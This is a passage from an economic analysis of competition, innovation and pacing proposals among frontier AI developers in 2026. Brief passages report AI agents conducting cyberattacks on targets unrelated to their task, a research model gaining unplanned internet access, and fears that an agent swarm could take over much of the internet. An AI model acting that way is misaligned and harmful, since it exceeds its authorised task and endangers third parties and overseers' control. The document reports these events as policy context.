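The extra money from higher prices seems to explain only part of the increase. Firms that competed with a cartel without joining it could also charge more, and their patents rose by about 6%. Kang concludes that extra money accounts for at least a quarter of the effect on members, and that managers' confidence in future profits could account for up to three quarters. Outsiders may have raised their prices by less than members did, in which case extra money explains more of the effect. Among listed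 companies, research spending rose most at those that relied on their own funds, but that comparison includes only 19 cartel members.

The 2005 step-by-step model predicts that evenly matched firms innovate less when they collude, but Kang suggests that real cartel members stopped competing on price and competed through innovation instead. If a product costs $8 to make and a cartel raises its price from $10 to $12, a better version that wins 1,000 customers from another member earns $4,000 instead of $2,000. Members gain this way only if the cartel lets them take each other's customers, and some cartels divide up the market to prevent that.

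### Why the industries gave different answers

The results for established firms mostly show that firms tend to do more research when they can keep more of the profit from an innovation. Intel would have spent more on research without AMD, cartel members patented more while they colluded, and Bell patented less after it lost its monopoly.

The exception is an innovation that would replace the firm's own profitable product, as in disk drives. For example, a Bell researcher developed an answering machine in 1934, but managers kept it secret because they feared people would make fewer calls if someone might record them.

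The pace of innovation across an industry also depends on who else could innovate. Many capable firms were waiting to sell telephone equipment, so opening the market added more research than Bell cut. Several small companies tried and failed to enter the processor market in the 1990s and early 2000s, so under a monopoly the industry would have lost little except AMD's own work. Cartels didn't need to exclude other firms, and their high prices helped outside competitors as well.

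Frontier AI looks more like processors in this respect, because few outsiders can afford the compute. If two leaders merged, a newcomer would probably not replace the lost laboratory. But no AI developer controls its rivals' access to customers as Bell did. The nearest equivalent would be a cloud company that develops its own models and refuses to rent chips to competitors. Breaking up such a company might speed up innovation even if a merger between two laboratories without such control had little effect.

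Export controls do the opposite of the Bell break-up, because they cut a developer off from chips and, as a result, from customers. The Bell evidence suggests that most of the lost innovation would be the excluded developer's own, and that the leaders might innovate slightly more.

### How frontier AI differs

Intel or a disk-drive maker would have to compete with its own past sales even as a monopolist, because its products last. A single AI firm wouldn't, because customers usually rent frontier models by the month or by the token and keep nothing when they stop paying. This removes the main reason for expecting a monopolist to innovate faster, but doesn't prove that it would be slower. When processors in Goettler and Gordon's model lost up to 20% of their quality each quarter, innovation fell more with two firms than with one. Buyers would use each processor for less time, so a firm gained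 less by having the better one. Vitamins aren't durable either, and the members of a cartel that operated from 1988 to 1999 filed more vitamin patents during those years.

Open models are more like processors, because a downloaded copy keeps working. If a Chinese developer shut down, American firms would still have to offer a better model than its last open release.

Market growth is a stronger reason to doubt that Intel's case applies to AI. OpenAI's stock of chips has grown rapidly, which suggests that new demand matters far more in AI than it did in PCs. Enough new buyers would reverse Goettler and Gordon's result.

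**Copying.** They estimate that a dollar of research achieves 3.9 times as much for a firm one step behind as for a firm at the frontier. With an advantage that large, a monopolist innovates faster than two equal firms, because neither of the two can keep a lead for long. If the advantage is only about 1.6 times, the two firms innovate 11% faster than the monopolist. If followers learn nothing, one of the two eventually gives up, and the monopolist again innovates faster. Nobody has measured this advantage for AI, and Denain and Wu's comparison of Chinese developers' compute spending with OpenAI's is too uncertain to help. If the advantage in AI differs from their estimate, that could reverse the inference or leave it unchanged.

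Outside finance weakens the comparison between frontier AI firms and cartels but does not reverse it. Intel and AMD spent 11% and 20% of their revenue on research. Frontier AI firms can spend far more than they earn, so they depend less on high prices today than many cartel members did. But investors provide that money because they expect large profits later. If confidence in future profits explains most of the cartel effect, a price war could slow AI research by making investors less willing to fund it.

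In simulations of two equal processor firms, the value of a lead depended on how much the firms copied each other. With the estimated amount of copying, a firm that fell behind could hope to lead again, and being several steps ahead instead of behind was worth $75 billion. Without copying, a lead tended to last and was worth over $300 billion, so the firms competed very hard at first. Once one was far enough behind, it stopped innovating and the leader slowed down. Averaged over the 75 years of each simulation, two firms without copying innovated more slowly than a monopolist.

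Frontier AI firms are still close together, and some of their leaders may believe that whoever builds AGI first will stay ahead. If so, their situation resembles the early years of that contest. A merger that left only one leader would then slow AI development over the next few years, even if a monopolist would be faster in the long run.

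## How closely matched the frontier AI firms are

In many race models, leaders respond to a rival one step behind and ignore a rival two or three steps behind, so the gaps between AI developers matter. Three American firms, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, are so close that their order changes from one test to the next. Estimates of how far behind the best Chinese models are range from about three to nine months.

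### The three American leaders

Epoch AI combines results from many benchmarks (standard tests of AI models) into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. In October 2026, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra shared first place with 169, and Google's Gemini 4 Argon scored 166, according to Mantell and Stewart (2026) in *The Epoch Brief*. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 on November 9, and it scored a record 174, as Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) reported in a later issue.

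According to Epoch AI, the best open-weight models were on average 8 points and four months behind the best closed ones in early 2026, so two points correspond to roughly a month. On that basis, Google was six weeks behind in October, and Fable 5.2 came out about two and a half months ahead of its best rival.

That lead lasted about a week. By November 17, according to Hong (2026) in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had roughly the same index score. OpenAI can't have built a model in a week, so it must have had this one nearly ready when Anthropic released Fable 5.2. A short public lead may therefore show only which firm released its model first.

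Other tests rank the same models differently. Fable 5.2 came first on an index from the benchmarking company Artificial Analysis, with GPT-6.2 Astra second and Google's Gemini 4 Carbon about two points behind Astra, according to *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026). But in *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) found that Astra came first on 206 tasks in fields such as chip design, law and biology, despite doing badly at software engineering. Hong gave Astra and Fable 5.2 tasks from Epoch AI's own work and graded the results by hand. Astra averaged 65%, 17 points below Fable 5.2, so two models can tie on an index and still differ a lot in practice.

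The scores also change over time. In *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, Lee gave GPT-6 Astra 166 and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 164, but by October Epoch AI listed them at 169 and 166. Although these revisions were about as large as the gaps between firms, both scores rose, so the order is more reliable than the scores. Bogaart and colleagues give GPT-6 Astra a 99% chance of being more capable than Fable 5.1, but only a 72% chance of being more capable than Opus 5.5, which has the same rounded score.

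The leading group is larger in some fields. In September, Meta's Muse Spark 1.3 did about as well as GPT-6 Astra at coding, according to Artificial Analysis' *Benchmarking GPT-6 Astra* (2026).

### How to measure a lag in months

*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures a follower's lag by counting the days since a publicly available closed model first scored as high. On December 3, 2026, the best open-weight model was Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese developer Moonshot AI, with a score of 337. Claude Fable 5.1 had reached that level 93 days earlier.

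When Moonshot published the model on November 4, the lag was only 64 days. It has grown by a day each day since and will keep growing until someone releases a better open-weight model. China therefore looks closer just after a Chinese release than just before one.

This method also measures the lag only for scores that open-weight models have already reached. Fable 5.2 scored 368 on the same index, and nobody knows when an open-weight model will reach that. If Anthropic had released a model that scored 500 instead, Kimi would still have been 93 days behind by this measure.

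Unreleased models make the true lag harder to see. Suppose an American firm finishes a model in March and releases it in June, and a Chinese firm finishes an equally good one in August and releases it immediately. The public lag is two months, but the true lag is five. If American firms held their models back for longer, the public lag could shrink while the true one grew. Even the release date can be unclear. Google, for example, gave Gemini 4 Argon to selected partners two weeks before releasing it to the public.

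Estimates of the gap also depend on the period and the subject. Epoch AI found that Chinese models have trailed American ones by seven months on average since 2023, with the gap ranging from four to 14 months. The four-month average for open-weight models in early 2026 suggests that the gap has narrowed. It is wider in cybersecurity, where Mantell and Stewart report that GLM-5.3, from the Chinese developer Z.ai, scored about as well in October as the best closed models had six or seven months earlier.

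The best open-weight models are Chinese. Raschka puts the leading American one, Amazon's Ergo, 177 days behind the frontier, almost three months further back than Kimi. If Chinese developers stopped releasing models, the best open model would therefore be about three months further behind the frontier.

### Nearly level or far behind

Some accounts put China almost level with the United States. *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), an article in the state-owned China Daily, gives a performance gap of around 3%, the smallest on record. Bloomberg's research arm had estimated 6% in June, down from 9% in May and 10% to 15% over the previous year, according to ChinaTechNews.com's *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026). In Moonshot's own tests, its earlier Kimi K3 model beat OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on 19 of 35 benchmarks and Claude Fable 5 on 12, by the count in scaling01's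 *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (2026).

China also has more developers, so one company's failure would not take it out of the contest. In *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab*, Gul (2026) contrasts three leading American companies with a changing group of dozens in China.

Ahmed (2026), by contrast, warns in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* that China could lag by up to nine months. Ahmed cites export controls, Chinese chips that are still maturing, and a crackdown on distillation, or training a model on a better model's output.

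The two views are closer than they seem, because a small percentage gap in scores can represent a long time. On Epoch AI's index, the 8-point gap between open-weight and closed models was about 5% of the leaders' score, but it represented four months of progress. Percentages on an index like this don't mean much, since its zero point is arbitrary.

The measured gap also depends on the benchmark. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026), in *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, argue that each benchmark suits only the models of a particular period, so a single set of tests can't measure the gap over several years. A leader and a follower might score 98% and 95% on an old, easy test but 60% and 40% on a new one.

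The gap looks larger than 3% on realistic work. When Epoch AI tried models on its own tasks in October, open-weight models struggled even with the well-defined ones, such as coding and data analysis, where closed models did best. A lag of three to seven months fits most of the evidence better than near-equality. But Cloutier and colleagues also think that GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 can do many of the coding tasks that made Anthropic so much money, so the followers are good enough to compete for some of the leaders' customers.

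### A much larger gap in computing power

One of China's largest AI data centres, at Horinger in Inner Mongolia, has about 7% of the computing capacity of the world's largest, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee (Cottier and Bye, 2026, *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap*).

This figure is based on satellite images of the cooling equipment, which indicates roughly how much power the buildings can use, and on estimates of when each building opened and which Huawei chips were on sale shortly before. The result is about 113,000 working chips, equivalent to 81,000 Nvidia H100s. The 90% range is 36,000 to 141,000, or about 3% to 12% of Colossus 2.

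Horinger will probably fall further behind. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* projects that the site will have 141,000 H100 equivalents by early 2028. Epoch AI also reports that the capacity of the largest AI data centre has doubled every seven months since August 2024. If that continued, Horinger would have only about 3% of the largest site's capacity in early 2028.

National figures also show a wide gap between the United States and China, which matters because a comparison between two sites could mislead if China had many more of them. Bogaart and colleagues report that since 2022, 72% of the world's AI computing capacity has gone to the United States and about 10% to China. Somala and Bye (2026) estimate in *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?* that Huawei will produce about 1/25 as much computing power as Nvidia, and they think Huawei is unlikely to catch up by 2030.

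Chinese models are surprisingly close given how much less compute China has. Under the square-root rule in Li Gan's model, a country with 10/72 of America's compute would progress at about 37% of America's speed and fall seven or eight months further behind every year. Chinese developers haven't fallen behind that quickly, so something must be making up for their shortage of compute.

Spillovers are a likely explanation, but Chinese developers could also rent American chips abroad until recently, and they may use each chip more efficiently. Bloomberg's analysts describe the Chinese approach as leaner. National totals also include chips that serve customers or do unrelated work, so the calculation doesn't show how much of the difference comes from copying.

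### Prices and customers

By the OECD's count, the number of developers offering the best performance at some price rose from two to eight in three years, which suggests a crowded market. Each also tends to hold its place for only a few months. In *The Emerging Market for Intelligence*, Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues (2025) also found frequent turnover among the leading models and their creators, using sales data from OpenRouter and Microsoft's cloud service.

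Other estimates of the fall in prices are much larger than the OECD's figure of nearly 80%, though the methods differ. Epoch AI estimated in September 2026 that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score was falling about 13-fold a year. In a later version of the OpenRouter study, Demirer, Fradkin and Tadelis estimate that the price of intelligence fell roughly a thousandfold.

Falling prices don't prove that firms are competing harder, because costs have fallen too. A firm that charges $20 for a service that costs $10 to provide keeps half of its revenue. If better chips and software cut the cost to $1 and the firm cuts its price to $2, customers pay 90% less and the firm still keeps half.

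Customers' choices suggest that competition on price is fairly weak. Demirer and colleagues found that open models cost about 90% less than closed ones of the same measured intelligence. Yet open models' share of the tokens customers used stayed below 30%, according to a passage from the study quoted in whoisnnamdi's *Tokens Aren't Fungible*.

Most firms also concentrate their use on one model, though more of them now use several. Demirer and colleagues interpret this increase as firms trying out alternatives rather than regularly depending on more than one model. Customers might still switch their main model when a better one appears, which would fit the rapid turnover. If so, a better model would win business more easily than a lower price would.

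Cutting the price of AI models hardly changes total spending on them in the short run. Demirer and colleagues' preliminary estimate is that a 10% price cut raises usage by slightly more than 10%. The two-firm model of 2005 assumes that customers' total spending is fixed, which is therefore a reasonable assumption for AI over short periods.

A leader can also raise its prices. OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra in September at $50 per million output tokens, two and a half times the price of GPT-5.6 Sol, although the two scored the same on Artificial Analysis' general index. This would be hard in an all-out price war. But Astra used far fewer tokens in coding, so a coding task cost about the same as before, and OpenAI priced its next version 20% lower in November.

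Today's prices may not show how much these firms could charge. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google charge software developers a simple price per token, with no subscription fee or volume discount. *How should AI be priced?*, a paper from the Toulouse School of Economics, interprets this as a sign that they are putting growth ahead of short-term profit.

### Revenue, losses and spending

The leading American firms differ more clearly in their finances than in their benchmark scores. *The Anthropic IPO turned AI into a two-horse race* (Pejic, 2026) reports third-quarter 2026 revenue of $17 billion for Anthropic and $10 billion for OpenAI. OpenAI's operating loss was 24 times as large as Anthropic's, although the two companies use different accounting methods. Anthropic also raised $107 billion from its share offering and a private share sale, and it receives 55% of business spending on AI model APIs,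 almost twice OpenAI's share.

Pejic concludes that only Anthropic and Google are still in the race, because Google can pay for its models out of its other businesses and makes its own chips. This seems premature, since OpenAI has one of the two best models. But the argument does show how the frontier could narrow to fewer firms even if none fell behind in research, because a firm with an excellent model might no longer be able to pay for the next one.

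The OECD reports that the five largest American technology companies spent $400 billion on capital investment in 2025 and are forecast to spend $660 billion in 2026. The leading AI firms also depend on each other's facilities. Epoch AI lists Anthropic as the user of Colossus 1, a data centre that belongs to SpaceX's AI business, which develops rival models. Owners of data centres therefore have some power over which rivals can keep up.

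### Where frontier AI fits in the theory

The three American leaders are close enough to count as level in most of the economic models. Chinese developers are harder to place because nobody knows how large a step in these models is. If one step is the five points by which Fable 5.2 beat the previous record, a developer four months behind is about one and a half steps back, and one seven months behind is nearly three. Measurements of the gap would then range from below to above two steps, the limit at which followers give up in Fudenberg and colleagues' patent race model.

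Chinese developers are still competing but have not caught up. On Epoch AI's index, they have been at least four months behind since 2023. They therefore look more like the fringe in Cavenaile and colleagues' model, which follows the leaders at a fixed distance, than like the laggard in the 2005 model, which eventually catches up. Raschka's figure of 64 days, from a different index, makes this less certain.

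On the 2005 model's scale from perfect collusion to all-out price competition, frontier AI is probably in the middle. Turnover among the leaders is fast, but customers pay large premiums for the models they prefer. The closeness of the three leaders doesn't help place it more precisely, because firms in that model are evenly matched more often when competition is weak.

Copying between the United States and China seems to be fast, judging by how well Chinese developers do with so few chips. Among the American leaders, parallel research explains the short leads better than fast copying does, as in the case of GPT-6.2 Astra. In the 2005 model, such easy copying would discourage research, yet these firms are putting enormous effort into research. We can't get the copying rate from the lag in either comparison, because the lag also reflects the follower's own research.

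### Competition and progress have grown together

AI has advanced quickly while the number of developers has multiplied. Competition may have sped up research, or rapid progress may have attracted new developers. Investors who expect AI to be enormously profitable could also be causing both trends.

Quarterly additions to the world's AI computing capacity have grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, according to Bogaart and colleagues. If a firm's research compute grew at that rate, then under Gan's square-root rule its research would speed up by almost 60% a year, even without rivals.

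Crediting competition only with the progress that compute doesn't explain could understate its effect, because firms may be buying so many chips in response to their rivals' purchases. AI systems now also contribute to AI research. Bogaart and colleagues mention this as a possible reason for faster progress after Fable 5.2 beat the trend, but they warn that its score is a single data point.

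## What AI firms did and said when a rival advanced, paused or was held back

Several times since 2022, one AI developer has moved ahead, paused or lost permission to sell its best models while its rivals could respond. It is often hard to tell whether the rivals' next moves were responses, because they may already have been planning them.

### Telling a response from a planned release

A firm can respond to a rival by releasing existing work sooner, which takes days or weeks, or by doing more research, which takes months to show up in a product. News reports mostly cover releases, so a change in release timing can look like a change in the pace of research.

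Some releases come soon after a rival's by chance. Suppose three firms each release a major model every 60 days, on unrelated schedules. After one firm's release, there is a 35% chance that a particular rival will release a model within three weeks, and a 58% chance that at least one of the two will.

A change in a firm's plans is better evidence that it was responding to a rival. The rival probably affected the timing of a release if the firm then brought forward its announced date, cut testing short or took staff off other projects, but probably didn't if the firm kept to a date it had announced before the rival moved. To show that research sped up, we would need to know how much compute the firm gave to research before and after the rival's move, and how that compared with its earlier plans. Outsiders have only rough yearly estimates of that compute.

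### When a close rival advanced

**ChatGPT, November 2022.** OpenAI heard in late 2022 that Anthropic was working on a chatbot, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, immediately told employees to fast-track a competing one. OpenAI released ChatGPT two weeks later, according to four people cited in Reuters' *Anthropic v. OpenAI* (2026). This is good evidence of a response, because the plan changed before the launch. But the underlying model, from the GPT-3.5 series, had finished training early that year, so the rivalry sped up the product's release but not the research behind it. Anthropic had no chatbot on the market, so OpenAI was reacting to the prospect of coming second.

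**Google, from December 2022.** Siegler (2026) recalls in *Pushing or Pacing or Pulling Back From the AI Frontier?* that ChatGPT's launch caught Google unprepared, even though Google had developed much of the technology behind it. Google's managers declared a "code red" within weeks, and in February 2023 the company announced its own chatbot, Bard. Bard first ran on a version of LaMDA, a model Google had presented in 2021, so this was again a faster release of existing work. In April, Google merged its two AI laboratories, Google Brain and DeepMind, and the combined laboratory released the first Gemini models that December. The merger is better evidence than Bard that Google changed its research as well as its release dates.

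We can't attribute all of this to rivalry, though. Google also learned from ChatGPT's popularity how many people wanted a chatbot, which would have been useful to know even if OpenAI had then closed. Microsoft was adding OpenAI's technology to its search engine, which threatened Google's most profitable business. Google's earlier caution fits the replacement effect, since a chatbot might have taken users from its own search engine. Google had less to lose by releasing one once a rival could take those users anyway.

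**OpenAI, December 2025.** Google released Gemini 3 on November 18, 2025, and it beat OpenAI's models on many tests. About two weeks later, Altman declared a "code red" and told staff to concentrate on improving ChatGPT and delay other projects, such as advertising. OpenAI released GPT-5.2 on December 11, 23 days after Gemini 3, which was too soon to have developed the model in response. Fidji Simo, who ran OpenAI's applications business, said the code red had helped with the release but wasn't the reason it came out that week. The change in staff priorities was a response to Google, but it favoured an existing product and didn't necessarily increase research at the frontier.

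**The share offerings, June 2026.** OpenAI and Anthropic also raced to sell shares to the public. In May, many advisers still expected OpenAI to move first, but Anthropic announced a confidential filing on June 1 and OpenAI followed a week later. Such filings take much longer than a week to prepare, so OpenAI's must have been well advanced already. According to Reuters, executives at both companies pressed their advisers for information about the other's plans, and some banks set up internal barriers to prevent leaks. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reports that by late September, Altman was saying OpenAI would delay its offering until it could "make confident safety decisions". OpenAI therefore didn't match its rival, although it was reportedly seeking at least $30 billion from private investors.

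Amodei and several colleagues left OpenAI to found Anthropic. In *Can AI's leaders really put aside rivalry for the common good?*, Murgia (2026) blames that split for a race-like push towards more powerful models. If Murgia is right, removing a Chinese developer would do little to ease the rivalry between the two firms. But in the laboratory races of Breitmoser and colleagues, a wish to beat the other player explained little of people's behaviour. Founders with a shared history may behave differently from strangers, but the money at stake could also explain most of these episodes.

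### When a distant rival advanced

DeepSeek's release of its R1 model on January 20, 2025 is the best-known case of a distant rival surprising the leading firms. OpenAI's Sam Altman welcomed the new competitor a week later and promised to bring some releases forward. OpenAI released o3-mini, a reasoning model, on January 31.

Altman had said on December 20, before R1 appeared, that o3-mini would come out around the end of January, and it did, so its timing doesn't show that OpenAI was responding to R1. R1 may have affected the terms of the release, because three days after R1 appeared Altman announced that free ChatGPT users would get o3-mini too. That would fit a response to a rival that competes mainly on price. OpenAI and its partners announced the Stargate project, a plan to spend up to $500 billion on data centres, the day after R1's release, but they must have started planning it earlier.

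Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, played down DeepSeek's achievement, writing in *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* (Amodei, 2025) that DeepSeek-V3, the model R1 was built on, was "not a unique breakthrough". If he believed this, DeepSeek had given Anthropic little reason to change its research plans. But he was also arguing for export controls, and a Chinese breakthrough would have made it harder to argue that they were working.

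In the race models, a leader that feels threatened can only work harder. A real firm can also ask its government for export controls to hold back a distant rival, which costs much less than building another data centre, though it can't easily do this to a domestic competitor.

### When a leader was held back

Leading AI firms stopped or fell back three times in 2026. All three interruptions were too short, and the circumstances too confused, to show much about whether rivals speed up or slow down when this happens.

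The Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models on June 12, and Anthropic restored them on July 1, according to Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026). The government also asked OpenAI, the obvious challenger, to limit its release of GPT-5.6 at first, so OpenAI wasn't free to take full advantage of the withdrawal. Anthropic couldn't sell its best models for those 19 days, but it could still work on their successors.

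OpenAI's pauses affected its research. On August 18 it announced a two-week pause in some of its reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error. According to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), the company then paused all training and evaluation of its most capable models from September 20 to October 1, after a research model gained limited internet access.

OpenAI's rivals kept releasing models. By Raschka's dates, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 came out around September 1, just as OpenAI's first training pause was due to end. Anthropic must have developed most of it before the pause began, so the release shows only that Anthropic didn't wait for OpenAI. OpenAI also kept releasing products. It launched GPT-6 Astra in September, and on September 29, during its second pause, it presented a new personal assistant and other products at its developer conference.

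Siegler compared the mood in August to a yellow flag in Formula 1, when drivers must slow down and may not overtake. He admits the comparison is imperfect because AI firms had no formal agreement to slow down. He lists less noble explanations for the lull: the firms may have been short of compute, trying to control spending before selling shares, or hoping to hinder newcomers. Microsoft and Amazon said they were comfortable letting others lead at the frontier. Both own large stakes in OpenAI and Anthropic, so they had less reason than an outsider to exploit a pause.

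A modest response by rivals would not be detectable from their releases. OpenAI's two pauses lasted about 25 days in total. A rival that worked 20% faster during them would have gained five days, or about a third of a point on Epoch AI's index at the rate of two points a month. Epoch AI's later revisions to its scores were much larger than that. The releases are therefore consistent with rivals carrying on as before, but they would look almost the same if those rivals had sped up or slowed down a little.

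### The call to pace the frontier

Executives' stated reasons are weaker evidence than their firms' actions, because executives are speaking to investors, regulators and employees, and their statements commit them to little. But the statements still show which rivals they think about, or want others to think about.

By July, over 1,100 employees of frontier AI labs had signed a statement asking the US government to support an international effort to pace AI development, according to the newsletter The AI Daily Brief. On September 6, *Pacing consensus* (Sloan, 2026) quoted OpenAI's Jakub Pachocki, who doubted that any lab could responsibly keep scaling up at full speed for much longer. He hoped voluntary slowdowns would become common until the industry had shared safety standards.

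On September 12, in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) made the most detailed proposal. A few days earlier, according to The Times of Israel's *Anthropic boss urges AI slowdown*, the researcher Jacob Coxon, who had worked at both OpenAI and Anthropic, quit the industry and accused the two companies of "gambling with our lives".

Amodei gave two reasons for slowing down. AI had advanced much faster since the summer because AI systems were helping to build their successors. And a swarm of OpenAI's agents had carried out cyberattacks on targets unrelated to their task. Amodei feared that within 6 to 12 months a similar swarm could take over much of the internet. The plan has three steps:

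1. Each frontier firm gives outside evaluators the kind of access an employee has, so that they can check whether it keeps its commitments.
2. Firms in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with government help where the law would otherwise prevent it.
3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance.

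Anthropic committed to the evaluators immediately, without waiting for its rivals. OpenAI made the same commitment, according to *Divisions emerge in the tech industry* (Huamani, 2026). Altman, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind endorsed Amodei's call. Hassabis had already proposed an industry body to test frontier models. Other technology leaders objected to the suggestion that their companies couldn't ensure safety by themselves.

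None of the supporters promised to slow down alone. Amodei's only unilateral step concerned verification, and the limits on speed were to come from an agreement among firms. Firms that thought rivals would overtake them if they slowed would act this way, but so would firms that wanted credit for restraint without practising it.

### Whether a lead over China gives American firms room to slow down

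Amodei claims that coordinated pacing would give safety researchers more time without the United States losing its lead, and that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk of something going seriously wrong. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) wants the United States to seek safety cooperation with China while "holding the line on export controls". Anthropic makes a similar case in a paper on AI leadership in 2028, crediting the controls with helping to protect the democracies' lead in compute.

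A hypothetical calculation shows how leading developers could use their lead to gain time for safety research. Suppose the best Chinese developer is seven months behind and advances as fast as the leaders do at full speed. If the leaders halve their speed, the Chinese developer catches up after 14 months. By then the leaders have made seven months' worth of progress, so they have gained seven months for safety research, equal to the lead they gave up. If export controls hold the Chinese developer to three quarters of the leaders' full speed, it catches up after 28 months and the leaders gain 14. On these numbers, Amodei's year or two requires a longer lead, effective controls or China's cooperation.

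A developer that relies heavily on copying would slow down when the leaders did, because it would have less to copy. The leaders could then take more time, and how long they could wait would depend less on export controls. How much more time they would have depends on how well Chinese developers can innovate on their own. Chinese models are only slightly behind and Chinese developers have far less compute, but these facts don't show how well they can innovate.

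American firms might not slow down even with a secure lead over China, because they also race one another. OpenAI hurried to launch ChatGPT because of Anthropic, more than two years before DeepSeek's R1. Google reorganised its laboratories because of OpenAI, and OpenAI changed its staff's priorities because of Google. By Epoch AI's measure, Chinese models have been at least four months behind American ones since 2023, yet the leading firms haven't used that time to slow down. Amodei himself proposes that firms in democratic countries agree on limits, which would be unnecessary if a lead over China were enough to slow them down.

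Supporters of export controls could argue that no firm regards a four-month lead as secure, and that the leaders might behave differently with a two-year lead. None of these episodes tests that possibility. But a longer lead over China wouldn't stop OpenAI from worrying about Anthropic. The firms would lose less by slowing down together, and one argument against doing so would disappear, but they would still need an agreement or a law to make them do it. There is much better evidence that American firms race one another than that they would slow down if China fell further behind.

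Export controls could also make cooperation with China harder. TechRadar's *Why are US AI giants calling for ‘Pacing The Frontier’* reports that China called the pacing proposal a "Cold War tactic". A government that can't buy the best chips has reason to suspect that an agreement to slow down would make its disadvantage permanent. But a country that expects to fall behind anyway might give up less by agreeing. The two governments have made some progress despite the controls, and Amodei welcomes the White House's steps towards a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents.

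### Who gains from pacing

In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) agrees with Amodei that commercial incentives can produce a race to the bottom, but points out that Anthropic is winning the race it wants to slow. Karpf doubts that the industry should regulate itself at all. Fudenberg and Koh cite critics who warn that government intervention could mainly protect established firms and their profits. Critics of the July statement raised similar objections and complained that the laboratories were asking Washington to stop work they could stop themselves.

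The critics have a point that a slowdown would benefit the leader. Suppose the leader is two and a half months ahead and a rule makes every firm go at half speed. The nearest rival would then need five months to reach the same level, so the leader would have the best model on sale for twice as long. A newcomer would also take longer to reach the frontier, and would have to pay for the same evaluators with less revenue.

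Self-interest doesn't explain the endorsements very well. Such a rule would hurt a firm that wanted to overtake Anthropic, yet Altman and Musk supported pacing. They might have valued keeping newcomers out more than catching up, or expected that no binding rule would follow, or they might simply have been worried. The rule's effect on competition depends more on its design than on anyone's motives. A limit that applied only to the most advanced firm, like the leader's pause in Fudenberg and Koh's model, would let the others catch up.

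Amodei writes that Anthropic tries to lead partly so that others will copy its safety practices, but he acknowledges that being ahead "also accelerates the field". This admission is somewhat credible because it doesn't flatter the company, and it fits how Google and OpenAI reacted when a close rival moved ahead. Amodei also writes that Anthropic has at times given up revenue or much of its lead for the sake of its mission.

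### The White House Accord

On September 29, President Trump and six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the administration's new term for AI. The companies were Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes four layers of control for companies that train and deploy frontier models:

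- internal controls that monitor a model's capabilities and alignment, including whether it hacks other systems
- an internal team that checks whether those controls work
- an independent outside auditor or evaluator
- an independent committee of the board that oversees the rest and makes sure the company fixes any problems

The companies also agreed to meet regularly to develop safety standards. The accord creates no new legal requirements, though these measures could become law later. Trump called it "morally binding" and said AI firms should police themselves. According to Basu, Amodei called it only "a start", while Trump's adviser David Sacks said the companies were accepting responsibility for safety.

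*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* points out that the accord has no penalties and no limit on how fast firms develop AI, and in the paper's model the accord doesn't slow the race. In practice, audits might slow a firm a little if it had to fix a fault before continuing, and a firm would accept such delays more readily if its rivals faced them too. But a firm that passed its audits could develop AI as fast as it liked.

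The firms could use the regular meetings to discuss the pace of development, though American antitrust law makes it risky for competitors to agree to limit their output. This is partly why Amodei asks for government support in his plan. In November, he proposed legislation that would go further than the accord by regulating the pace of frontier development and setting speed limits to stop AI from fully taking over its own improvement.
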